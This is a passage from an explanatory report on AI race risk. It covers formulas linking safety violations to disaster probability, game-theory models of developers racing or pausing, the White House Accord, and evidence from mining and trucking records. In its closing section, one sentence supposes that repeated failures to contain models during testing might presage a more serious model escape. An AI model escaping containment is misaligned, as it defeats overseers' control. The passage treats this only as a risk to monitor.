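The value of q matters far more here than the formula. Raising q from 0.1% to 5% raises the chance of at least one disaster from a level an optimist might accept to roughly three in four. Nobody has measured q for AI developers, so a single figure such as 23% would give a false impression of precision.

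The choice of which developers to count also affects the result, more than the choice of formula does. Under the experiment's rules, only C would face a setback, because it wins the race with 28 steps against 24 for B and 21 for A. The share rule applied to C alone gives about 15%, compared with 23% under the compounding rule. Nearly all of that difference comes from leaving out A and B, since the two rules give C almost the same risk. Leaving them out is reasonable if a losing developer abandons its product, but it is a serious omission if B's untested systems are already running.

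The formulas' results would diverge if the log continued. After twenty more rounds without a violation by anyone, the share rule would halve C's risk to about 7%, while the compounding rule would leave it at 15%. Neither formula accounts for the fact that B's violations all came at the end.

### What speaks for each rule

The share rule is easy to explain. Fernández Domingos and Han gave it to their participants in one line of instructions, which would have been difficult with an exponent. The violation share is also easier to estimate from inspections. An inspector who checks twenty randomly chosen rounds out of two hundred and finds five violations can estimate the share at about 25% without knowing the full history. The rule also fits a race of fixed length that ends in one decisive trial, which is how the early AI race models represented disaster.

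The share rule's main weakness is that p_r is meaningful only for a particular number of rounds. If A, B and C merged their records into one log of sixty rounds, the violation share would be 43%, and the same p_r of 18.2% would give a risk of about 8%. That is lower than C's risk on its own, even though nobody's conduct has changed. The compounding rule gives 23% whether the records are separate or merged. A modeller can repair the share rule by raising p_r as the record grows, but working out by how much usually requires a chance of disaster per violation.

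The compounding rule is therefore the better default for comparing developers with records of different lengths, or for estimating how much risk another year of violations would add. Its uncertainty lies in q, which accident records from other industries might help to estimate. However, the rule needs a full count of violations, so every hidden one lowers the estimate. It also treats violations as independent, so it may overstate the danger when a developer keeps skipping the same test. For a fixed number of rounds and a maximum risk of around 10%, the two formulas give nearly the same answer, so the simpler share rule is adequate. A modeller who uses the share rule for a longer or more dangerous race should be able to explain which repairs justify letting safe rounds cancel old violations.

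## When danger depends on capability and pace

Giving later violations more weight changes how B and C compare in the invented log. Suppose the hazard from a skipped test grows with capability, rising by 0.1 percentage points each round from 0.1% in round 1 to 2% in round 20. C's sixteen violations then add up to a cumulative hazard of 0.136, and B's eight, all in the last eight rounds, add up to 0.132. Each runs a risk of a little over 12%. If the hazard grew with the square of the round number, B's total would be about one and a half times C's.

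Weighting rounds in this way still requires a list of violations. Some recent models need no list because they track how far a developer's systems are ahead of what safety research can handle. In these models, the hazard continues for as long as the systems stay ahead.

### Violations without rounds

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms, each with a capability level that rises as it develops its technology. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a separate, steady rate. There is no hazard while the leading firm's capability is at or below the threshold. Once its capability exceeds the threshold, the hazard is positive and may grow with the gap.

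Being above the threshold is a violation measured continuously. The modeller checks at every moment whether the leading system is ahead of safety, and by how much, rather than checking once per round whether a developer skipped a step. If the hazard is the same at every distance, only the time spent ahead matters, and the risk follows the compounding rule with very short rounds. If the hazard grows with distance, each month ahead is weighted by how far ahead the system is, much as late and skipped tests are weighted by severity.

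The two measures can disagree about the same developer. A developer may comply fully with weak rules and still be far above the safety threshold, or file a report late and be well below it. The continuous measure reflects the danger more directly, but it is much harder to observe, because nobody can look up the safety threshold the way an inspector can find a missing test report.

Under the formula used for the fuel pumps, a hazard of 1% a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard (H) of 0.12 and a probability of disaster of about 11%. A 75% probability requires an H of ln 4, or about 1.39, which would take more than eleven years at 1% a month. Halving H from 1.39 to 0.69 lowers the probability only from 75% to 50%.

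### State hazard and step hazard

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) distinguishes state hazard from step hazard, a distinction he credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. State hazard is the danger per month of having a system of a given capability in the world. Each month gives the system more chances to do harm. Step hazard is the danger, per unit of new capability, of training a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how far capability rises, not how fast.

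Step hazard stops during a pause, but state hazard continues at the level it had reached when development halted. Suppose a developer's planned improvements carry a total step hazard of 0.2, its systems carry a constant state hazard of 0.01 a month, and the work takes ten months at normal speed. The total hazard is then 0.3, and each month of pause adds 0.01.

| Schedule | State hazard | Step hazard | H | Probability of disaster by completion |
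|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal speed, 10 months | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 26% |
| Six-month pause on the way | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 30% |
| Half speed, 20 months | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 33% |

In this example, both the pause and the slowdown make disaster more likely, because the developer still takes every dangerous step and spends longer exposed to the risk from the systems it already has. Delay reduces the total risk only if something useful happens in the extra months, such as safety research that makes later systems less dangerous, or if the developer never takes the remaining steps.

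Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, apply this reasoning to technology as a whole. If any risky technology already exists, halting development is not safe. Faster development can lower the total risk by bringing protective technology sooner and by making society richer and so more willing to pay for safety. They conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is typically above zero and may be high.

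They treat step hazard, which they call transition risk, separately. In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they say that running dangerous experiments sooner leaves the total risk unchanged unless the hazard is strictly convex in the pace of experiments, meaning that doubling the pace more than doubles the hazard. If doubling the pace exactly doubles the hazard, the danger is twice as intense but lasts half as long, so the total stays the same. If the hazard quadruples, the total doubles. The exception may well apply to a developer in a hurry, because haste is a common reason for skipping checks.

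Their conclusion does not support AI developers racing ahead. Gan points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) that they treat technology as one-dimensional and study only its speed, so protective and dangerous technologies speed up together. But a developer that moves staff from safety to capability research speeds up dangerous technology at the expense of protective technology.

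### When stopping ends the danger

The simplest case to analyse with game theory has only step hazard. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. The hazard depends on how advanced the leader is and disappears once both have stopped, although they keep earning from what they have built. It is as if disaster could happen only when a firm first reaches some unknown level of technology.

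A firm deciding whether to go a little further compares the proportional gain in its future profits with the risk of losing all of them. If the next step would raise profits by 8% and carries a 5% risk, the firm takes it. If the gain is only 3%, it would rather stop, as long as its rival stops too.

A firm's gain from continuing depends on its rival's position, which sets a lower and an upper limit on how far the firms go. The lower limit is the point where a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress. No equilibrium ends earlier because, by assumption, a firm's own progress is at least as valuable, relative to its profits, when its rival is more advanced. The upper limit is the point where a firm level with its rival would stop if it wrongly believed the rival was about to stop. Beyond that point, even this overoptimistic firm sees no gain in continuing. When each firm can see the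 other's progress, a firm that stops at the upper limit knows that its rival will notice and stop too.

These limits can still allow a great deal of danger. In one of their examples, firms compete for shares of a growing prize while the hazard rises exponentially. With one set of their illustrative values, the formulas give a lower limit of about 1.9 units of technology and an upper limit of about 3.5. The probability of a disaster before reaching the lower limit is about 44%, and before reaching the upper limit about 78%. In one equilibrium, both firms go to the upper limit. Perfect information and mutual trust do not prevent this, because the only loss each firm counts from a disaster is its own profits.

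Disaster can become more likely if there is a random delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped. If the average delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race forever, which makes disaster certain, though there are still other equilibria in which they stop. If the average delay is short enough, and the losses from a racing rival stay within certain bounds, both firms stop in every equilibrium. They overshoot the upper limit by an amount that shrinks roughly in line with the average delay. In the worked example, however, slow news alone makes racing forever an equilibrium only if the average delay exceeds 15 units of time, while two racing firms would expect to survive for just one unit.

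Distrust between the firms does more damage. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm may be a type that never stops, whatever its rival does. The results below use the values from their example and an average delay of two units.

| Chance each firm gives its rival of being rational | Result |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Both race until disaster in every equilibrium |
| About 9% to 17% | Rational firms may stop at once or race forever |
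| Above about 17% | The chance that two rational firms race forever has a limit, which falls as trust rises |

At 50% trust, that limit is about 4%. The thresholds are low because disaster is so likely in this example that even a small chance of stopping the race is worth a lot.

Faster news can also make disaster more likely. Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. If news takes three units of time on average, the firms can agree to stop together, since waiting to check on the rival would be too dangerous. If it takes one unit, waiting is safe enough that each firm prefers to see the other stop first, and both race until disaster. If it takes half a unit, stopping first is worthwhile in some situations, so endless racing is no longer certain. A small improvement in monitoring could therefore break a fragile agreement that a large improvement would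 have supported.

All of this assumes that stopping ends the danger. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a state hazard, which stays at its highest level after both firms stop. A firm then stops when the proportional gain in profit from another step falls below the increase in the hazard divided by the sum of the discount rate and the current hazard. The discount rate is how fast the firm marks down future profits. With a 5% discount rate and a hazard that rises by 2 percentage points per step, a firm facing a 5% hazard stops once another step adds less than 20% to its profits. A firm facing a 35% hazard keeps going until the gain falls below 5%. A higher current hazard prolongs the race because the firm has less expected future profit to lose.

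### When danger lasts until safety catches up

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* lies between these cases. During a pause, the danger continues until the rising safety threshold catches up with the developer. Suppose the leading developer is six months of full-speed work ahead of the threshold, which rises half as fast as the developer can work. The pause must then last twelve months. If the hazard stays at 1% a month, the developer runs an 11% risk of disaster even if it pauses immediately. If the hazard starts at 1% a month and shrinks in proportion to the gap, the risk is about 6%.

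Each firm can change its speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. The two main patterns of behaviour are racing and pacing. In racing, both firms always go at full speed. In pacing, two firms that are level stay on the safety threshold and move up with it. If one is ahead, it may wait for the other to catch up. Which pattern can last depends on the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard at which racing from the threshold would be worth as much to a firm as it is under the actual, changing hazard.

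The table uses profit values from Fudenberg and Koh's examples, in which a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2 and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1.

| Effective hazard, safety at half of full speed | Effective hazard, safety at 90% of full speed | What can last |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Below 0.1 | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.1 to 0.2 | Either |
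| Above 1 | Above 0.2 | Pacing, but not racing |

The first column shows where the boundaries come from. Profits grow at a rate of 1 if both firms race and 0.5 if both pace at half speed. Racing therefore adds 0.5, and a hazard above 0.5 outweighs that gain. But a firm whose rival will race anyway loses more by slowing down, because its own growth falls by 1 while the rival does just as much damage to its profits. It slows down only if the hazard is above 1.

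Between the boundaries, both firms would prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. In one example with an effective hazard of 0.9, a firm with a small lead considers slowing down until its rival catches up. If the rival always races, slowing down would earn the firm 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit. Racing straight away would earn it 0.3448, about 1.5% more, so it races.

Higher risk favours pacing in this model, whereas permanent state hazard prolonged the race in *Racing to Ruin*. The results differ because firms here can return to zero hazard by waiting, so they have a safe future to protect. Faster safety progress and more patient firms also favour pacing. But if two level firms start far enough above the threshold, even the pacing strategy has them race, because waiting to return to safety would cost too much profit and leave them exposed for too long.

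Secrecy matters too, since developers use their newest models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag before a rival can see a new model. If the lag is six months and safety advances at half speed, a firm that secretly speeds up gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before anyone can respond. Pacing fails with any lag when the effective hazard is low, can survive any lag when it is high, and at intermediate levels survives only if the lag is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could reveal internal progress sooner.

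### Adding safety research and a prize

In the Fudenberg and Koh papers, firms cannot affect safety progress. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, includes safety research directly in the hazard:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × pace] × e^(−S)

F is the capability of the developer's best system, h(F) is the state hazard at that capability, and k(F) is the step hazard per unit of new capability. Pace is how fast capability rises. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both kinds of hazard. In Gan's main scenario, a year of ordinary safety research raises S by about 1.03, which cuts the hazard at every later capability level to 36% of what it would have been.

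The scenario covers the period from an AI that automates the engineering work of machine learning to one that outperforms human scientists in every field. Three labs each decide what share of their computing power to spend on capability research. Because computing power doubles every six months, halving a lab's share from 50% to 25% lengthens the period from 18 months to only 22.

Each lab gains from finishing early, partly because it discounts later profits but mostly because a head start improves its chance of winning a commercial prize. A catastrophe caused by any lab destroys the profits of all three, but each lab counts only its own third of the loss when it speeds up. A racing lab therefore accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. Labs under a common rule, which sets the same research share for all to maximise their joint profits,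 would accept it for a reduction of 0.0025.

| Arrangement | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

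Gan states that the 18 months and the 75% in the first row are inputs. He set how strongly the prize rewards speed so that racing labs would choose the 50% share that corresponds to those figures. The other rows are results. Computing power would grow almost 3,000-fold in 69 months, so by the end even the 0.06% share would be more than all the computing power the lab had at the start.

One lab cannot achieve much of this alone. If it cuts its share to 0.06%, its rivals slow only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. Removing the prize's reward for speed closes most of the gap between racing and the common rule, but making each lab count the full damage from its own research would also lower the risk substantially, to 33%. Labs race at 50% only when the prize rewards speed and they do not count the full damage from their research.

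Requiring every lab to raise its safety share from 5% to 25% lowers the risk only from 75% to 53.6%, partly because the labs respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing power. The common rule with the same safety share gives a risk of 4.1%.

Real labs would probably speed up less than the modelled ones, because they need revenue to pay for computing power. Gan leaves customer revenue out of the labs' payoffs to isolate the incentive to develop faster, so the modelled labs accept a split of 25% for safety and 75% for capability research, which leaves nothing for customers. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan takes extra safety resources from customers while keeping capability on its original schedule. The best timing puts most of the extra effort early on and lowers the risk from 75% to 51%.

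### What the results depend on

The 75% figure is a judgment about a period of full-speed development, and nobody has measured it. It comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts and policy proposals. The same example supplied the 18 months, the number of labs and a 40% risk under strict regulation, which Gan used to work out how productive safety research is. He assumed that state and step hazard contribute equally, and that three quarters of the danger falls in the second half of the rise in capability, which takes the last three months. This implies an average hazard of about 2% a month for the first fifteen months and 35% a month for the last three.

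Gan also ran the model with a full-speed risk of 25%. The common rule then lowers the risk to 3.8%, so the benefit shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. He notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%. If the full-speed risk is below about 12%, the model cannot account for labs choosing a 50% research share, because discounting and the neglected damage alone would push them to race even faster. But the surveys were not specifically about full-speed development, so they do not show that 75% is too high.

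Slowing down reduces risk only if safety research makes progress. At the racing pace in the main scenario, a month of delay removes about 0.108 from cumulative hazard, because more safety knowledge is available when later systems arrive. It also adds 0.026, because existing systems are in use for longer. If safety research produced no new knowledge, only the added exposure would remain, so delay would raise the risk at every pace, and neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down. A shorter development period also weakens the case for delay, because each month at a given capability is more dangerous. If full-speed development took nine months instead of eighteen, a month of delay would add 0.064.

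The same uncertainty affects limits on risk. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan examines the AI Futures Project's idea of capping each company's risk, for example at 1% a month. Three companies at that cap for 18 months would run a combined risk of about 42%. Gan combines a similar cap with a promise to delay no capability by more than a year, so that a foreign rival cannot take the lead. Without safety research, the final system's hazard would be about 57 times the cap. Even if all computing power went to safety, reducing the hazard to the cap would take 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as in the main scenario, no policy could meet both limits. If it were somewhat more productive than that, a lab could meet both by doing safety research first and then following the full-speed schedule, at a total risk of 8%.

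An agreement to pause can also weaken with time. In Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), two countries halt capability research, but their computing power keeps growing, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that cheats could catch up. In the paper's example, the trailing country would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause and under 6 after two years. Monitoring must therefore become more intensive, and after about 19 months it costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 32 months. Without an agreement, if the trailing country races, some domestic limits on the leader can raise the global risk, because the rival catches up when both have very capable systems.

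### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord sets out four layers of protection for each company, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*: controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee that oversees the results. The accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it does not name a common auditor or set a single testing method.

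Gan applies his model to the accord and concludes that it would not slow the race. The accord sets no penalties and no limit on the pace of development, so each lab gains as much from speeding up as before. The audits could still reduce risk by making labs do more safety research, and he uses the fall from 75% to 53.6% to illustrate how large the reduction might be. If the audits instead made safety research more productive, labs would race faster, which would cancel roughly 26% to 34% of the benefit.

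The model treats the accord as a change in safety effort that leaves labs free to choose their pace, and the conclusion about speed follows almost directly from that. Gan says the model does not measure how well the monitoring works. An auditor who finds a serious flaw might persuade a board to delay a release, which would slow development without a formal speed limit.

A clean compliance record under the accord can also be misleading. A company could complete every audit on time, with a violation share of zero, while its systems moved further ahead of what anyone knows how to control. Audits could help rivals slow down together if they revealed internal progress early, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model with hidden systems, but the accord does not require companies to publish the results.

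## Estimating the link from industries that record violations and accidents

So far, every value of q, the chance of disaster from each violation, has been an assumption. In mining and road transport, US inspectors have recorded millions of violations, and government databases list the accidents. Researchers have compared the two to estimate how much more often accidents happen where violations are common. Most found a modest link but learned very little about its shape.

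### Mine citations and injuries

The US Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) must inspect every surface mine at least twice a year and every underground mine at least four times. Inspectors issue a citation for each violation they find, and mark it "significant and substantial" if the violation is reasonably likely to lead to a serious injury or illness.

Friedman, Shannon and colleagues (2023), in *Poor adherence to dust, noise and safety regulations predict injury rates*, studied US underground coal mines from 2000 to 2019, using yearly totals for each mine. Every ten significant and substantial violations in a year were associated with a 2.0% higher injury rate, or about 0.2% per violation. A single violation of rescue and recovery procedures was associated with a 1.8% higher rate, about nine times as much. This gives some support for weighting violations by type, as long as the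 difference reflects the danger of the violations themselves and not just other features of mines that neglect their rescue plans.

The study also includes a measure close to a violation share, because mines have to take dust samples and researchers therefore know how many chances each mine had to fail. Injury rates were 2.9% higher for each 10% increase in samples over the legal limit. If 10% here means ten percentage points, and the pattern holds over the whole range, a mine that failed every sample would have about a third more injuries than one that failed none. Under the share rule, the mine that failed none would have no injuries.

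*Interpreting MSHA Citations Through the Lens of Occupational Health and Safety* (Yorio, Willmer and Haight, 2014) found a link in the opposite direction. The study followed more than 13,000 mines of all kinds and compared each year's citations with the next year's injuries, allowing for the number of employees, their hours and the mine's earlier injuries. Ten extra "significant and substantial" citations were associated with about 8% fewer injuries the following year in 2003–2005, and 3% fewer in 2006–2010. Both results are statistically significant, but with so many mines even trivial differences would be.

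The two findings are compatible. A citation is evidence that a mine is badly run, but it also forces its operator to fix the hazard. Yorio and colleagues counted only the following year's injuries, so they probably picked up more of the second effect. Friedman and colleagues found a similar reversal after deaths. A mine's injury rate was 11.9% higher in the year of a fatality and fell by 10.4% in the next. An undetected violation prompts no such correction, so estimates from detected violations may understate the danger of hidden ones.

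Yorio and colleagues grouped mines by number of citations and found that injuries fell roughly in proportion as citations rose from one group to the next. This tests the shape of the link, but for the benefit of enforcement rather than the danger of violations. The coal mine figures come from a model that assumes a constant slope, so they can't test the shape. With a slope this gentle, the shape hardly matters. A hundred violations would raise injuries by 20% on a straight line and by 22% if every ten violations multiplied the rate by 1.02.

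A newer approach predicts accidents without estimating a slope. In *Temporal machine learning for predicting accidents and violations in the mining industry*, Kelley and Roghanchi (2026) trained models on each mine's history of accidents and violations to predict whether it would have a particular type of accident in the next quarter. The models did better than chance, particularly for common accidents, and worked best for underground coal mines. This supports using records to decide which mines to worry about. However, the models don't estimate the risk per violation, and much of their accuracy may come from past accidents.

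### Truck drivers' violations and later crashes

*Predicting Truck Crash Involvement* (Markus and Murray, 2022) compared the 2017 records of 583,805 US truck drivers, all stopped by inspectors in early 2019, with their crashes in 2018. Of the drivers inspected in 2017, 51,651 had at least one moving violation, such as speeding. In 2018, 6.73% of these drivers crashed, compared with 4.72% of the 185,849 who had no moving violation. The crash rate was 43% higher among drivers with a violation, with a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 48% calculated from the counts.

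The American Transportation Research Institute (2022), which published the study, overstated the findings when it announced that more than 25 kinds of violation and conviction increased the likelihood of a crash. Drivers with one violation often have others, so the link between one violation and crashes may partly reflect the others. Markus and Murray also ran a regression on 217,815 drivers that included all the recorded behaviours together. Its results are in odds, the chance of a crash divided by the chance of no crash, which are close to probabilities when crashes are uncommon. The intervals below are calculated from the study's standard errors.

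| Driver's earlier record | Increase in later crashes, unadjusted | Increase in odds, adjusted | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 113% | 48% | 37% to 59% |
| False or missing logbook | 49% | 16% | 12% to 20% |
| Speeding violation | 47% | 26% | 20% to 33% |
| Working-hours violation | 47% | 13% | 10% to 16% |
| Failure to yield right of way | 141% | 114% | 43% to 220% |

Most of the increases shrink by half or more. Part of this drop occurs because a driver who works too long may also falsify the logbook, and the regression divides the shared effect between the two violations. The adjusted figures still don't account for how far each driver drove. Someone who drives twice as far has more chances both to crash and to be inspected.

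The ranking is reliable only for common violations. Across the four editions of the study since 2005, drivers with any moving violation were between 29% and 43% more likely to crash. For reckless driving, the increase was 325% in 2005, not statistically significant in 2011, and 104% in 2022, when the estimate was based on ten crashes among 95 drivers. Some violations do not predict crashes. Drivers with a medical certificate violation crashed slightly less often than those without one.

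The study records only whether a driver had a violation, not how many, so it can't show whether crash risk rises with violations in a straight line or a curve. It does show that drivers with no moving violation in 2017 accounted for 72% of the crashes among inspected drivers in 2018. If AI development were like trucking in this respect, a formula that gives compliant developers zero risk would miss most of the accidents.

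A trucking company is a closer parallel to an AI developer than a single driver is. Markus and Murray describe two older studies of companies, one from 1996 that used traffic citations from Indiana and Michigan, and one from 2001 that covered 13,829 companies. In both, companies whose drivers had more citations or convictions tended to have higher crash rates, which again is only enough to rank companies by risk.

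Official records leave out violations that nobody caught. The Driver Behaviour Questionnaire can capture them because drivers report how often they speed, tailgate or break other rules. In a 2010 meta-analysis, de Winter and Dodou found a correlation of 0.13 between self-reported violations and crashes, on a scale where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. A correlation this small can still matter, because crashes are rare and depend heavily on luck, which keeps any such correlation low. The 43% increase among truck drivers, for example, corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.04. A bigger concern is that drivers usually report both their violations and their crashes, so frank people may admit to more of each.

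### From a relative risk to a probability per violation

Converting a percentage increase into a value of q also requires the probability of a crash without the violation. In the truck regression, a driver with none of the listed behaviours has a 4.5% chance of a crash the next year.

1. A probability of 4.5% is odds of 0.045 ÷ 0.955, or about 0.047.
2. A speeding violation multiplies the odds by 1.26, which gives 0.060.
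3. Odds of 0.060 are a probability of 0.060 ÷ 1.060, or about 5.6%.

The violation therefore adds about 1.1 percentage points, with an interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.4. The unadjusted figures (7.27% of drivers with a speeding violation crashed, and 4.96% of those without) would give 2.3 points, about double. If the violation adds a separate chance of a crash on top of the 4.5%, as in the compounding rule, that chance, q, is about 1.2%.

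This value of q is per recorded violation. If the police record one in a hundred instances of speeding, and all instances are equally dangerous, q falls to about 0.01% per instance. The value of q also depends on what counts as a disaster. Only 2.1% of the crashes in the study were fatal, so if speeding raises the number of fatal crashes by the same proportion as other crashes, one recorded violation adds about a 1 in 4,400 chance of a fatal crash.

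Speeding in 2017 predicts a crash in 2018 because it reflects how the person usually drives. It cannot cause the later crash, so this q is a poor measure of the danger of the act itself. The link fits the share rule, read as a measure of general habits, better than it fits the compounding rule.

### Why recorded violations can mislead

Inspectors look hardest where they expect trouble. Since the explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in April 2010, MSHA has made monthly "impact inspections" of mines with many violations, accidents or complaints. ISHN's *MSHA finds fewer violations but frequent violators persist* reports that in one month inspectors issued 150 citations at eleven such mines, or about fourteen each. That is close to what the average mine received in a year between 2006 and 2010. If accidents lead to more inspections, and those inspections find more violations, accidents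 and recorded violations will rise together even where the violations did no harm.

Violation counts also depend on how inspectors work and what happens to citations afterwards. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General recommended changes at each of those stages in its audit *MSHA Can Improve How Violations Are Issued, Terminated, Modified, and Vacated* (2021). MSHA leaves cancelled citations out of its statistics, so its totals tend to drop as mine operators win their appeals. In trucking, brake violations fell between the 2018 and 2022 editions of the crash study. A brake engineer told Markus and Murray that inspectors can't properly examine disc brakes, which are increasingly common, with the wheels on. Fewer recorded violations may therefore mean safer brakes or brakes that are harder to inspect.

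Mines and companies with many violations differ from others in ways their violation records don't show. They may have older equipment, tired workers or managers who ignore complaints. In the coal mine study, mines with safety committees had 14.5% fewer injuries, a bigger difference than seventy significant and substantial violations would predict. An insurer can use a bad record as a warning without knowing the reasons behind it, but a regulator needs to know them, because forcing a badly managed company to obey one more rule may leave most of the danger in place.

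Enforcing one rule can also lead people to break another more often. A University of Arkansas study found that after the US government required electronic devices to log truckers' working hours, companies with a single truck had 43% fewer working-hours violations but 26% more unsafe driving violations. Drivers who could no longer falsify their hours may have been rushing to finish within the legal limit. Counting only working-hours violations would have missed the increase in unsafe driving.

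### Whether small accidents predict fatal ones

Most of these studies count ordinary injuries and crashes, whereas the race models are about disasters. The usual way to link the two is the accident triangle. In the 1930s Herbert Heinrich studied about 50,000 incidents and concluded that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 near misses. Safety managers took this to mean that all three have the same causes, so preventing small accidents would also prevent deaths.

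Heinrich's original data are no longer available, so nobody can check his ratio. Fred Manuele, a safety writer, argued that fatal accidents often happen without smaller ones as a warning.

Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, tested whether less severe incidents predicted later deaths at 27,446 US mines between 2000 and 2012. In 668 cases, a mine had at least one death in a year. Before adjustment, each permanently disabling injury multiplied the odds of a death at the same mine the next year by 6.6. Much of that increase reflected mine size, because mines with more hours worked have more accidents of every kind. After adjusting for hours worked and other incidents, the multiplier fell to 1.37, with an interval of 1.05 to 1.82. For near misses it fell from 1.08 to 1.02, and less serious injuries no longer predicted deaths.

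They found a clearer pattern in working days lost or restricted through injury. Compared with mines that lost none, and allowing for hours worked, the odds of a death the next year were:

| Days lost or restricted in the year | Odds of a death next year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 0.95 times | 0.64 to 1.35 |
| 17 to 100 | 1.75 times | 1.32 to 2.30 |
| More than 100 | 2.69 times | 2.09 to 3.44 |

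This looks more like a threshold than a straight line. However, Yorio and Moore tried various groupings and chose boundaries where the effect changed noticeably, which makes steps more likely to appear. The days also measure past harm rather than broken rules, so the table is weak evidence for a threshold in violations.

The mines reported about seven injuries for every near miss, because the law requires them to report only serious near misses, such as roof falls and explosions. Their raw counts therefore did not form a triangle either. The triangle's shape depends heavily on the reporting rules.

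Yorio, Haas and colleagues (2020), in *Lagging or leading?*, repeated the analysis for 24,910 mines between 2006 and 2017 and got partly different results. Each additional near miss or less serious injury raised the odds of a fatal event the next year by 2% to 4%, but disabling injuries no longer had a significant effect. They found that near-miss reports rose by 67% in the year after a death. Workers may have become more willing to report near misses, in which case a rising count would indicate better safety habits.

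The same paper also cites research that found the opposite in construction and commercial aviation, where fewer reported injuries or incidents went with more deaths. One explanation is that people hide problems when they are under pressure to report low numbers. A refinery can also lower its injury rate by preventing falls and cuts without making an explosion less likely. After the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, the US Chemical Safety Board concluded that injury rates do not effectively predict the risk of a catastrophe.

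The triangle is most useful when applied to one type of hazard at a time. From 23,000 serious incidents, the safety researcher Linda Bellamy concluded that small accidents can reveal the causes of large ones, but only if both involve the same type of hazard. Small gas leaks, unlike twisted ankles, may be warning signs of an explosion.

Deaths are also too rare to be a reliable measure of how safety changes from year to year. According to MSHA's figures for coal mining, the fatal injury rate more than quadrupled between 2020 and 2021, when deaths rose from 3 to 12, while the rate for all injuries rose by about 1%.

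### What carries over to AI development

The mining and trucking studies are more useful for choosing the structure of an AI risk model than for estimating its numbers. They support giving compliant developers a baseline risk above zero and weighting different kinds of violation differently. Bellamy's finding suggests keeping a separate tally for each type of danger. For example, repeated failures to contain models during testing might warn of a more serious escape, but they would be little evidence about whether a model will help someone make a weapon.

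Neither the value of 1.2% for q nor the 43% increase applies to AI developers. Even if breaking the rules also raised their risk by 43%, the added probability would depend on their baseline risk, which nobody knows. The increase would be 0.04 percentage points with a baseline of 0.1% a year, and 4.3 points with a baseline of 10%.

Mining rules also differ from AI rules because many of them target known causes of death. The US Congress passed the Coal Mine Health and Safety Act of 1969 after an explosion killed 78 miners in Farmington, West Virginia, and added rules in 2006 after more fatal accidents. AI developers and legislators are writing rules for disasters that have not happened, so some of the rules may prevent nothing, and they may not cover some of the worst dangers. Breaking an AI rule could therefore be much more or much less dangerous than breaking a mining rule.

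Waiting for better data is not a solution. Suppose developers who follow the rules have a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year and those who break them have a 2% chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test, researchers would need about 2,300 developer-years of records from each group. Ten developers, five in each group, would take about 460 years to produce these records and would cause about 70 disasters in that time.

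Smaller incidents are common enough to study now. Researchers could compare the safety steps each developer skipped with later cases in which it lost control of a model. Ideally, the data would come from outside evaluators who look equally hard at every company. Researchers would also have to adjust for how much each developer uses its models, as the mining studies adjust for hours worked.

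## Learning from violations that caused no accident

Comparing developers' accident rates would take centuries of records, but each developer already has its own record of violations. A developer that has skipped a test twenty times without an accident has some evidence about q, the chance of disaster from each violation. This evidence is usually weaker than it feels, and people who rely on it tend to take more risks.

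### What a clean record rules out

Surgeons face this problem when a new operation has not yet harmed anyone. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them of the rule of three. If a complication has not occurred in n operations, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. The rule works well when n is above 30.

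The 3 comes from the same multiplication as the compounding rule. The chance of n harmless trials in a row is (1 − q)^n, and setting this to 5% gives the highest q that is still reasonably compatible with the record. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − q is close to −q when q is small, so q is about 3/n. If the true risk were higher, such a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time.

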